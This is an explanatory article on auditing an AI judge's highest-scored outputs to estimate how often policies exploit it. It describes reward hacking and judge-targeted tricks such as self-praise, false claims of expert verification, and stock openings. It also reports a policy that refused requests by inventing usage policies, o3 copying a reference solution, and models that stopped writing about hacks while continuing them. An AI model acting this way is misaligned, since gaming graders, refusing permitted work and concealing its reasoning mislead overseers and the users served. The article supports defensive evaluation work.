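# Auditing the highest-scoring outputs under a model judge to estimate how often the judge is exploited

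## What a model judge is and what an audit of its top scores is for

A model judge is a language model that scores the outputs of an AI model. Developers use the scores to train the model and to pick the best of several drafts. An audit of the top scores checks the judge's highest-rated outputs for defects that should have lowered their scores, and estimates how many scored well by exploiting the judge.

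Researchers call the model that writes the outputs the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. The judge is usually a separate model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for a feature the company is retiring, describes the same arrangement. Some judges return one number for the whole output, and others compare two outputs. Many use a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met.

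Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the example of a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely diagnosis. The grading criteria give high weights to naming the right condition and recognising an emergency, and a low weight to mentioning the usual treatment. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 5, 4 and 1, an answer that names the condition and the treatment but overlooks the emergency scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6. A language model decides whether each criterion is met, and any of those decisions can be wrong.

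Where an answer key or a test suite exists, developers can often do without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the key or run the code. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, point out that training on such checks does not extend easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly. Medical advice, research reports and fiction are examples. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model that compares responses with a fixed reference for tasks without a checkable answer, and a rubric judge for research reports. Developers like rubrics because people can read them and see what earns credit. But rubrics are still a stand-in for quality, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based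 Reinforcement Learning*, because training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the judge used in training applies it.

### Two sources of pressure on the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. An answer that scores 0.9 in a group averaging 0.6 therefore becomes more likely, whatever the reason for its score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

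Best-of-n selection involves no training. The system draws n outputs for one prompt from a fixed policy, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search for the judge's maximum, so a defect confined to the top percentile of scores can determine what users receive while barely changing any average. The policy does not need to be trying to cheat. If one draft in 64 happens to contain something the judge overrates, best-of-64 selection will tend to pick it.

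### False positives and false negatives

When a judge accepts or rejects outputs, its false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. When a judge gives graded scores, both rates depend on the cutoff for acceptance.

Model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems in which a language model used as a verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4%. In another study, however, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

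Those figures come from mathematics, where researchers can count the errors using an answer key. For open-ended work, they need another reference. Mahmoud and colleagues used the majority vote of three frontier models as the reference and compared candidate judges with it on each criterion, using answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly marked met | Medical: wrongly marked not met | Science: wrongly marked met | Science: wrongly marked not met |
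|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

In every row, the two error figures for a domain and the judge's agreement with the panel add up to 100%, so the error figures are percentages of all verdicts. The false-positive rate defined above is a percentage of only the criteria that the answer failed to meet, so it must be higher. If half the science criteria were unmet, for instance, GPT-4o-mini's 19.8% would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 40%. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

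An audit of top scores checks for false positives. It misses good outputs that the judge marked down, because those are further down the ranking.

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer because the rubric left something out. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this from judge error. In their experiments, a stronger judge made far fewer errors, though still some, and did not make up for the rubric's omissions. Even after training with a strong judge, rubric-based judges preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Auditors who only check answers against the same rubric would pass them.

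### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

The damage from a false positive depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to cause it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, its probability does not depend on the question or the wording. It is systematic if it depends on features of the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to cause systematic errors, for example by writing the keyword, but it cannot learn to cause random ones.

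Random errors leave good answers with an advantage. The chance that the judge accepts a good answer exceeds the chance that it accepts a bad one by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

For the MATH-500 verifier above, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If its errors were random, it would accept roughly 84 of every 100 correct answers and 34 of every 100 incorrect ones, so training would still push in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. Experiments broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

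Errors that a policy can trigger have different effects. Egashira and colleagues took a correct checker for decimal arithmetic and added a rule that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. According to figures from Gupta and Joshi, the policy solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt with the correct checker, but levelled off at 64.3% with the "Certainly" rule and fell to 0.6% with the "python" rule. The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur, and performance collapsed even where that rate was very low.

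Real judges can be swayed by such words without anyone planting them. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" produced average false-positive rates of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1, and in one training run 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as that opening phrase. An exploit that works on the judge's habits in this way is called a judge-targeted trick. Other examples include self-praise and false claims that someone has checked the work.

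An error rate measured on last year's outputs may therefore be a poor estimate for the outputs a policy produces now. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how a judge's errors changed during training. A Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used a hidden answer key only for measurement. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The size of this effect is specific to the set-up, because Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was far smaller, around 0.1. The worrying result is that the judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers after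 training, which a check carried out beforehand would have missed.

### Why agreement with humans does not settle the question

Developers commonly validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones and reporting overall agreement. This leaves some questions open, as an example used in later sections shows. A developer has 10,000 answers from one policy to open-ended medical questions, with no answer key. A model judge has scored every answer against a rubric, and the developer plans to train on the 500 with the highest scores. Those 500 are the top slice, the set of outputs above a chosen score cutoff.

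Suppose a doctor sorted all 10,000 answers into good and poor, and the judge's verdict matched the doctor's on 9,500 of them. Most teams would be pleased with 95% agreement, but the figure is the same wherever in the range of scores the 500 disagreements fall. If they are spread evenly, 25 of them are among the 500 top-scored answers, and the other 475 answers in that group deserve their place. If 200 of them are in that group, two in five of the answers the developer is about to train on are poor.

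Real judges can also agree fairly well with reference labels overall but be poor at choosing the best response to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated moderately with the reference labels (r = 0.47), but picking the top-scored response to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all four candidates were good or all four were poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and the judge very often gave its top score to more than one candidate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges for research agents and likewise found them less accurate at picking the verified answer from a set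 of flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time.

Neither result shows that anything fooled the judge. A judge that gives ties is uninformative, which is a lesser problem than a judge whose top-scoring outputs share a trick. Liu and colleagues found evidence of the second problem when they trained judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" model. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold standard roughly as well as judges that didn't, but the policies trained on them behaved very differently. Policies trained on non-reasoning judges got rising scores from their own judge and falling scores from the gold standard. Policies trained on reasoning judges got high scores from both by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. Someone would have to read the high-scoring outputs to notice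 this.

### The audit in outline

OpenAI advises developers to check whether a policy scores well with the model grader but badly with human experts. That comparison can show a problem on average. An audit also estimates how many of the top outputs are affected, and by what.

In an audit, the team first defines faults and exploits. A fault is a defect that should have lowered the score but did not. An exploit is a feature of the output shown to have raised its score without raising its quality, whether or not the policy intended it. Showing this takes separate tests, such as removing the feature and having the judge score the output again. The team then draws a sample, mainly from the top-scoring outputs, and auditors search each one. The auditors may be people or models instructed to find faults. Because they will miss some, the team also plants flaws in certain outputs beforehand and uses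 the share caught to estimate auditor recall, the share of the faults or exploits present that auditors find. The team also measures the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that auditors wrongly flag. It uses both rates to correct the findings and estimate the exploit rate, the share of outputs in a stated population that contain an exploit, with an error bar.

The exploit rate depends on the population over which it is measured. If 50 answers in the developer's top slice contain an exploit and none below it do, the rate is 10% in the top slice and 0.5% across all 10,000 answers. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant here because the developer is about to train on the top slice.

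Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to this measure in a laboratory setting in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. To make the bias visible, they added a known one, such as a bonus for self-praise, and tracked what percentage of high-scoring outputs contained the matching shortcut as training went on. They knew what to count because they had built the bias in. Auditors of an ordinary judge start without a list of exploits and have to find them before counting them.

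## Why faults collect among the highest-scored outputs

An output can get a high score because it is good, because the judge overrates it, or both. The outputs at the top of a ranking are therefore more overrated, on average, than the rest, even when the judge has no overall bias.

### Selection favours overrated outputs

Write an output's score as

s = q + e,

where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the output. Suppose that q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. Across all outputs the average error is then zero, but among outputs with a particular score s it is

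E[e | s] = s × var(e) / (var(q) + var(e)).

On average, error makes up the same share of a high score as it does of the variance in scores. If error accounts for a fifth of the variance, it accounts for a fifth of a high score.

If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, scores have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. An output scoring 2.24 is then two standard deviations above average. Its expected error is 0.2 × 2.24, or about 0.45, and its expected quality is about 1.79. Roughly 84% of outputs with this score are overrated, compared with half of all outputs. If the 10,000 medical answers in the earlier example followed this pattern, the average error among the top 500 would be about 0.46.

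Under this model, outputs with higher scores are still better on average, just not by as much as their scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but found that real selection did not follow it. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used the smaller models to pick the best of n outputs, with n up to 60,000. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen output first rose and then fell. Independent normal errors cannot produce that fall, so the smaller models' errors must have been of some other kind.

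Grading errors at the top also do the most damage in training. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning that penalizes moving away from the original model, training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), and a smaller β lets the model move further. With β at 0.2, the factor for an output scoring 0.9 is about seven times the factor for one scoring 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used this theory to calculate the effect of different grading errors. When the reward reversed the order of the best outputs, results looked acceptable after light training but collapsed after heavier training. When it ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded everything else, results came close to the best achievable.

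### Rare, large errors are worse

Under the normal model, very large errors are extremely rare. Exploits may not fit that model, since a successful trick can add a lot to a poor answer's score. Suppose instead that the judge is exactly right about 99 outputs in 100 and overrates the remaining one by 5 points. The variance of the error is still about 0.25, but the top of the ranking looks very different.

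| Outputs scoring above | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, rare large errors | Share with the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.3 | over 99% |

A stricter score cutoff selects better outputs when the judge's errors are normally distributed. But if the judge makes rare, large errors, raising the cutoff eventually leaves almost only outputs that it scored far too high, and average quality drops back to nearly that of a random output.

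*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting high-scoring outputs depends on the tail of the judge's error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs scoring above a cutoff approaches the overall average as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit instead.

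It is less clear which case applies to real judges. Kwa and his co-authors used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, and the Llama model had not been trained against the reward model. The proofs about average quality above a cutoff also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and his co-authors say seems false in practice. Without that assumption, average quality can be even lower. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case in which error depends on quality and average quality above the cutoff falls towards zero, the lowest value possible in that model.

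A rubric score capped at 1 has no tail in the strict sense. This makes little practical difference to an audit, because an exploit that gives a poor answer full marks still puts it level with the best answers.

### How a 1% problem becomes a 38% problem

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a cutoff without any assumption about normal distributions. Suppose that 1% of the developer's 10,000 medical answers contain an exploit, and that a strict cutoff passes 60% of those answers and 1% of the others. Then 60 of the 100 answers with an exploit score above the cutoff, along with 99 of the other 9,900. Exploits make up 60 of 159, or about 38%:

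0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.38.

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that a random answer contains an exploit are 1 to 99. Answers with an exploit pass the cutoff 60 times as often as answers without one, so the odds among answers that pass are 60 times higher, or 60 to 99.

The developer's actual top slice is larger, at 500 answers. It must contain the same 60 exploits and could contain all 100, so its exploit rate would be between 12% and 20%. A looser cutoff dilutes the exploits, and a slice holding 5% of the outputs can have at most 20 times the overall exploit rate.

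A random sample of 100 answers from all 10,000 would contain one exploit on average, and would contain none about 37% of the time. A random sample of 100 from above the strict cutoff would contain about 38 exploits. Auditors would have to read nearly 3,800 answers sampled from the whole population to expect as many.

Auditors' flags are also more likely to be correct where exploits are common. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, shows that only about 16% of the best detector's flags are correct when 2% of citations are fake. If 38% were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 85% of its flags would be correct.

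All of this depends on the two pass rates, which the developer does not know, so an audit has to estimate the share of exploits in the top slice directly.

### What happens when the system picks the best of n

Best-of-n selection has the same effect within each prompt. With the variances used above, the best of four drafts is overrated by 0.23 on average and the best of 16 by 0.40. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in systems that rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small test. The final version's score overstated its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

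That noise came from short tests, and longer tests reduced it. Asking a model judge again may not help in the same way, because an answer that fools it once often fools it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same vote cut the rate by a quarter.

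Iyengar also proved that as n grows, the accuracy on a question of a system that always submits the top-scored candidate approaches the share of correct answers among candidates in the highest score band. That share can be higher or lower than among the other candidates, and Iyengar found examples of both. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that combined many verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% from selecting by judges' accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, the combined score gave only about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

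Larger sampling budgets have another effect, which comes from the prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share ε of wrong ones, and the policy answers correctly with probability α. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (ε = 5%), the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 5% on a prompt the policy gets right half the time, and 49% on a prompt it gets right one time in 20. This share doesn't depend on the number of samples. But a developer who samples more will get an accepted answer to more of the hard prompts, where accepted answers are most likely to be wrong.

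In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction. A Qwen3-8B model wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then drew 100 accepted solutions from each group. Three mathematicians with doctorates divided up the solutions and checked them without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong in the group that took two attempts, 35% in the group that took three or four, and 49% in the group that took five to eight.

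With 100 solutions per group, the step from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that. The verifier was an answer-matching program, so many of the false positives were solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A model judge that reads the reasoning might catch some of these. But good answers to hard prompts are scarce, so false positives would still make up a larger share of its high-scored outputs on those prompts than on easy ones.

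The evidence on research agents also supports this, but it mixes two problems. *Time to REFLECT* gave judges a checked piece of work by a research agent along with four to seven copies, each with a deliberate flaw, and counted a success only if the original scored strictly higher than every copy. A judge scoring at random without ties would pass half the time against one copy and one time in six against five, so some drop in accuracy is inevitable with a larger set. Even against a single copy, the best judges were right less than 55% of the time, and some weak judges were almost never right. Rates that far below half suggest that the weak judges often gave both versions the same score.

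### When the top slice shows little

Ties are common, and they weaken the case for auditing only the top-scored outputs. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and the Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that on one scale the share of responses given the maximum score ranged from 14% when the evaluation was in Chinese to 39% when it was in Japanese. If 3,000 of the developer's 10,000 answers got full marks, the top 500 would be an arbitrary selection from them. Even if those 3,000 included all 100 exploits, the exploit rate among them would be only 3.3%.

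Ties also explain much of the poor selection that Landesberg found in the best-of-4 test. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and its top score was tied in 99% of cases. It picked the best response 32% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. In a separate test on pairs of responses, asking the judge to compare the two directly cut ties from 60% to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. The coarse scale caused most of the judge's apparent inability to tell good responses from bad, so an audit of its winners would find many mediocre responses that had not exploited the judge.

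Sometimes the highest-scored outputs contain few faults. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a verifier for number puzzles chose wrongly 3.1% of the time when picking from 32 answers, some right and some wrong. Taking the most common answer was wrong 24.7% of the time. In *UniScale* (2026), wrong answers got widely scattered verifier scores averaging about 0.60, with no sign that they clustered among the highest scores.

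When good answers are scarce, only a very accurate judge can keep bad ones out of the highest-scored outputs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions, in which about a fifth of the answers were correct. Selection with a perfect verifier got 77% of the questions right, the maximum possible because the other questions had no correct answer to choose. Reversing a random 10% of the verdicts lowered this to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. When only one of a question's 32 answers is correct, a verifier with a 10% error rate accepts about three wrong answers, any of which may be selected instead.

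### Exploits that never reach the top

Some exploits turn a very poor answer into a middling one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that when a rubric adds up weighted criteria, a policy can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. A medical answer might rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and still be far below the cutoff. Exploits also differ in how much they help. In the game-like tests of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), reading a hidden solution file reliably raised a model's win rate, while exploiting bugs in the game's logic often had little effect on it.

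If the cutoff passes only 0.5% of answers with an exploit and 1% of the rest, then by Bayes' rule a 1% exploit rate overall falls to about 0.5% in the top slice. An audit there could find no exploits while the policy was learning one. GRPO rewards answers that score above their group's average, so an exploit that raises a score from 0.2 to 0.5 is rewarded when the group averages 0.4, even if 0.5 is below the cutoff. Auditors can only catch this by also sampling below the cutoff.

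A single cutoff for all prompts also misses many best-of-n winners. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The highest scores overall therefore come disproportionately from prompts on which nearly every response scores well. On a hard prompt, the winning response may score 0.5 and fall below the cutoff, even though the user receives it. For a system that uses best-of-n selection, the outputs to audit are the winners for each prompt, whatever their scores.

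## Telling an exploit from an ordinary error

Auditors who read high-scoring answers will find many kinds of defects, most of them unrelated to gaming the judge. To count exploits, a team needs auditors who record defects the same way and a test that shows which defects raised the score.

### A coding guide for auditors

The guide below has five codes, each with an invented example from the developer's medical answers. An answer can get more than one code. For each code assigned, the auditor copies out the passage that led to it, because later tests involve editing that passage.

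A factual or logical error is a false statement or a conclusion that doesn't follow. An answer makes a factual error if it tells a healthy adult that 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual limit, is safe. A borderline case is an answer that tells a healthy 70-year-old to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, which many doctors once advised but guidelines now discourage. The team should agree beforehand which guidelines to apply, and as of what date.

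An unsupported claim or citation has no evidence for it, such as a reference to a trial of 4,000 patients that never took place. *HARVE* (2026) includes a taxonomy of ways to fool reward models, with categories for legal text. It separates made-up sources from real citations that do not support the point. Auditors can catch the second kind only by opening the source. A true claim with the wrong source is a borderline case. The claim is not a factual error, but the citation is still coded as unsupported, usually at low severity.

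Sometimes the policy does an easier task than the one set. For example, a patient asks whether a new rash could be a reaction to an antibiotic, and the answer explains clearly and accurately what causes rashes in general. Some AI solutions to Erdős problems failed similarly, by answering a question that Erdős had not intended. An answer that explains that nobody can tell without seeing the rash, then lists the signs of an allergic reaction, is borderline. Auditors should not use this code if the answer states that it has narrowed the question and a doctor would have narrowed it too.

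An answer can also meet the rubric in letter only. Suppose a criterion asks for a recommendation of emergency care. The answer tells a man with crushing chest pain to rest and book an appointment, but its closing list of general tips includes "in an emergency, call an ambulance". A man who followed this advice would stay at home. A case is borderline if the criterion asks for the right diagnosis and the answer gives three candidates, with the right one second. Doctors often work from such lists, so auditors should accept the answer if it explains how to tell the candidates apart. They should code a list of fifteen as meeting the rubric in letter only. This code does not cover answers that properly meet every criterion but get worse in ways the rubric leaves out, which Mahmoud and colleagues also observed. For those answers, auditors should code the defect itself and note that no criterion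 covered it.

The last code is for a suspected attempt to trick the judge, such as an answer that ends "A panel of specialists has verified this response" when there was no panel. "I rechecked the dose calculation" is borderline, because it may be true and useful to the patient. Auditors should code it only if it is false or gives the patient no useful information. In a more elaborate case, Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer already met, and then praise the answer repeatedly. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge in a benchmark, tended to treat the extra requirements as the user's own.

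Auditors also give each defect a severity level.

| Severity | Effect on the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None that matters | Empty self-praise |
| 2 | The answer is worse, but its main advice stands | A true claim with the wrong source |
| 3 | The answer fails to do what the patient asked | A general account of rashes |
| 4 | A patient who follows the answer could come to serious harm | The paracetamol dose |

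A defect's severity is a poor guide to how many points it added to the score. Self-praise, for example, is at level 1 but might still add two points. The team should also decide beforehand which levels count as faults, since a defect as small as a misspelt word probably should not.

### Why an error is not yet an exploit

The judge may have scored the paracetamol answer highly for its clear explanation and missed the wrong dose. If correcting the dose leaves the score unchanged, the error is a fault but not an exploit. The invented trial is an exploit if the judge gives the answer 9.3 with it and 8.4 without it, because the false citation added 0.9 points. A correct and complete answer can also contain an exploit, such as self-praise at the end that raises its score.

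Under Gupta and Joshi's narrower test, a judge's error is exploitable only if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. This test suits a study of training but is too strict for an audit, because best-of-n selection can pick out a trick that the policy writes only once in a thousand drafts.

### Whether the policy has to mean it

Well-known definitions of exploits do not require intent on the model's part. DeepMind (2020) described specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the US Center for AI Standards and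 Innovation, defined cheating in evaluations by the damage it does to the measurement's validity.

Intent is also hard to prove. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which models had to solve hacking challenges within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

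There is still a case for counting only deliberate gaming. People who hear that 10% of a model's answers contain an exploit may conclude that the model is dishonest. The right remedy may also depend on the cause. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates behaviour that a flawed training reward has reinforced from cheating on an assigned task. If a judge overvalues the word "genuinely", a policy can learn to use it without planning to exploit the judge, and fixing the judge should correct this. A model that writes "this response deserves a high score" because it knows another model will grade the response may need different training. The post does not argue for an intent test, but it gives a good reason to distinguish the two cases.

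Some hacks do look deliberate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, another forum post, cites a coding task on which OpenAI's o3 copied the reference solution's output and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. Medical answers are less likely to include such explicit evidence that an exploit was deliberate.

The choice of definition can greatly change the rate. Suppose auditors find a fault in 120 of the developer's top 500 answers, and re-scoring shows that 50 contain an exploit. In 5 of those 50, the policy's written reasoning mentions pleasing the judge. The fault rate is 24%, the exploit rate is 10%, and the rate of exploits shown to be deliberate is 1%. If the developer had not saved the policy's reasoning, that last rate would be zero for the same answers. Training can also lower it. The second forum post describes an OpenAI experiment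 in which penalizing a model's reasoning about hacks taught it to stop writing about them, but only slightly reduced the hacking.

The 10% figure is the useful one for deciding whether to train on the 500 answers, because training would also reinforce the other 45 exploits. Evidence of intent is more relevant to how far the developer should trust the policy on other tasks. Auditors should record it separately when they find it.

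### Counterfactual re-scoring

To find out whether a feature raised the score, the team removes it and asks the judge to score the answer again:

1. Mark the suspected passage.
2. Remove it and change nothing else.
3. Go back to the original and make a control version, by cutting a neutral passage of about the same length and leaving the suspected trick in.
4. Have the judge score all three versions repeatedly, with the same prompt and settings as before.
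5. Compare the averages.

Suppose the judge marks out of 10, the top slice starts at 9.0, and the suspected trick is the sentence about the panel of specialists. The original answer averages 9.2, but only 7.1 without that sentence. A control version that instead omits a closing pleasantry of the same length averages 9.1. Removing text accounts for about 0.1 points of the drop, so the trick added about 2.0. The answer would have been well below the top slice without it.

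The original needs fresh scores because it was selected partly for its first score. An answer that got 9.4 partly by luck might average 8.8 when rescored. An auditor who compared the edited version with the old 9.4 would wrongly attribute that drop to the trick.

This shows only that the feature raised the score. The feature is an exploit only if it also failed to raise quality, so a doctor should compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. The fictional panel is easy to classify, but a bulleted summary is harder because it might both raise the score and help the patient.

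An answer that contains an exploit counts towards the exploit rate even if it would have made the top slice anyway, as when a trick raises its score from 9.3 to 9.6. It helps to report both how many answers contain an exploit and how many would have missed the cutoff without one.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar procedure to find superficial features that sway text classifiers, and adds checks that an audit could use. A program confirms that the feature is gone, and a separate language model confirms that the meaning is unchanged. A feature counts only if the average shift in the classifier's output when it is removed, across many texts, is statistically significant and meets a minimum size. The minimum is useful because one-sided significance tests of 50 harmless features at the 5% level would wrongly implicate two or three of them on average.

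### When re-scoring misleads

Noise in a judge's scores can hide small effects. If repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of about 0.22 with ten scores per version, which is small enough to detect a trick worth 2 points. A trick worth 0.3 points would need about 44 scores per version for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Some judges give the same text the same score every time and so look free of noise, but a trivial change of wording might still move the score. With such a judge, the team should try several different control edits.

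Edits can also change more than the auditor intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to begin with a consonant. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the rise alone didn't show that the model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which meant the first letter had made no difference.

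Reber and colleagues compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. In an audit, a model would remove the trick, the same model would put it back, and the judge would score both versions, which should have had the same incidental corrections. Across many outputs, this gives the right average effect if the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the trick's effect. For a single output, the errors may not cancel. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several reward models, much of the models' apparent preference for long answers disappeared.

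Testing suspected tricks one at a time can miss those that interact. Suppose an answer falsely claims expert review and also declares that it meets every criterion, and either statement alone is enough to raise the judge's score from 7.0 to 9.1. Removing just one statement leaves the score at 9.1, so separate tests would make both seem to have no effect. Auditors can avoid this by removing every suspected trick at once and, if the score falls, restoring them one by one.

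Some judges hardly respond to the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and rubric fixed and reversed the response, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though ambiguous rubrics and badly constructed responses may explain some of the failures. An unchanged score from such a judge does not show that a passage was harmless. The team can check for this problem by putting an obvious error into the answer. If the score doesn't fall, re-scoring will not reveal much about that judge.

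### When the trick is the style

To test whether a judge is rewarding a confident tone or an air of mathematical rigour, an auditor can rephrase the answer and see whether the score changes, since these qualities run through the whole answer and can't be cut out. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment of this kind with process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and report that 43% of a policy's reward gain disappeared after rephrasing.

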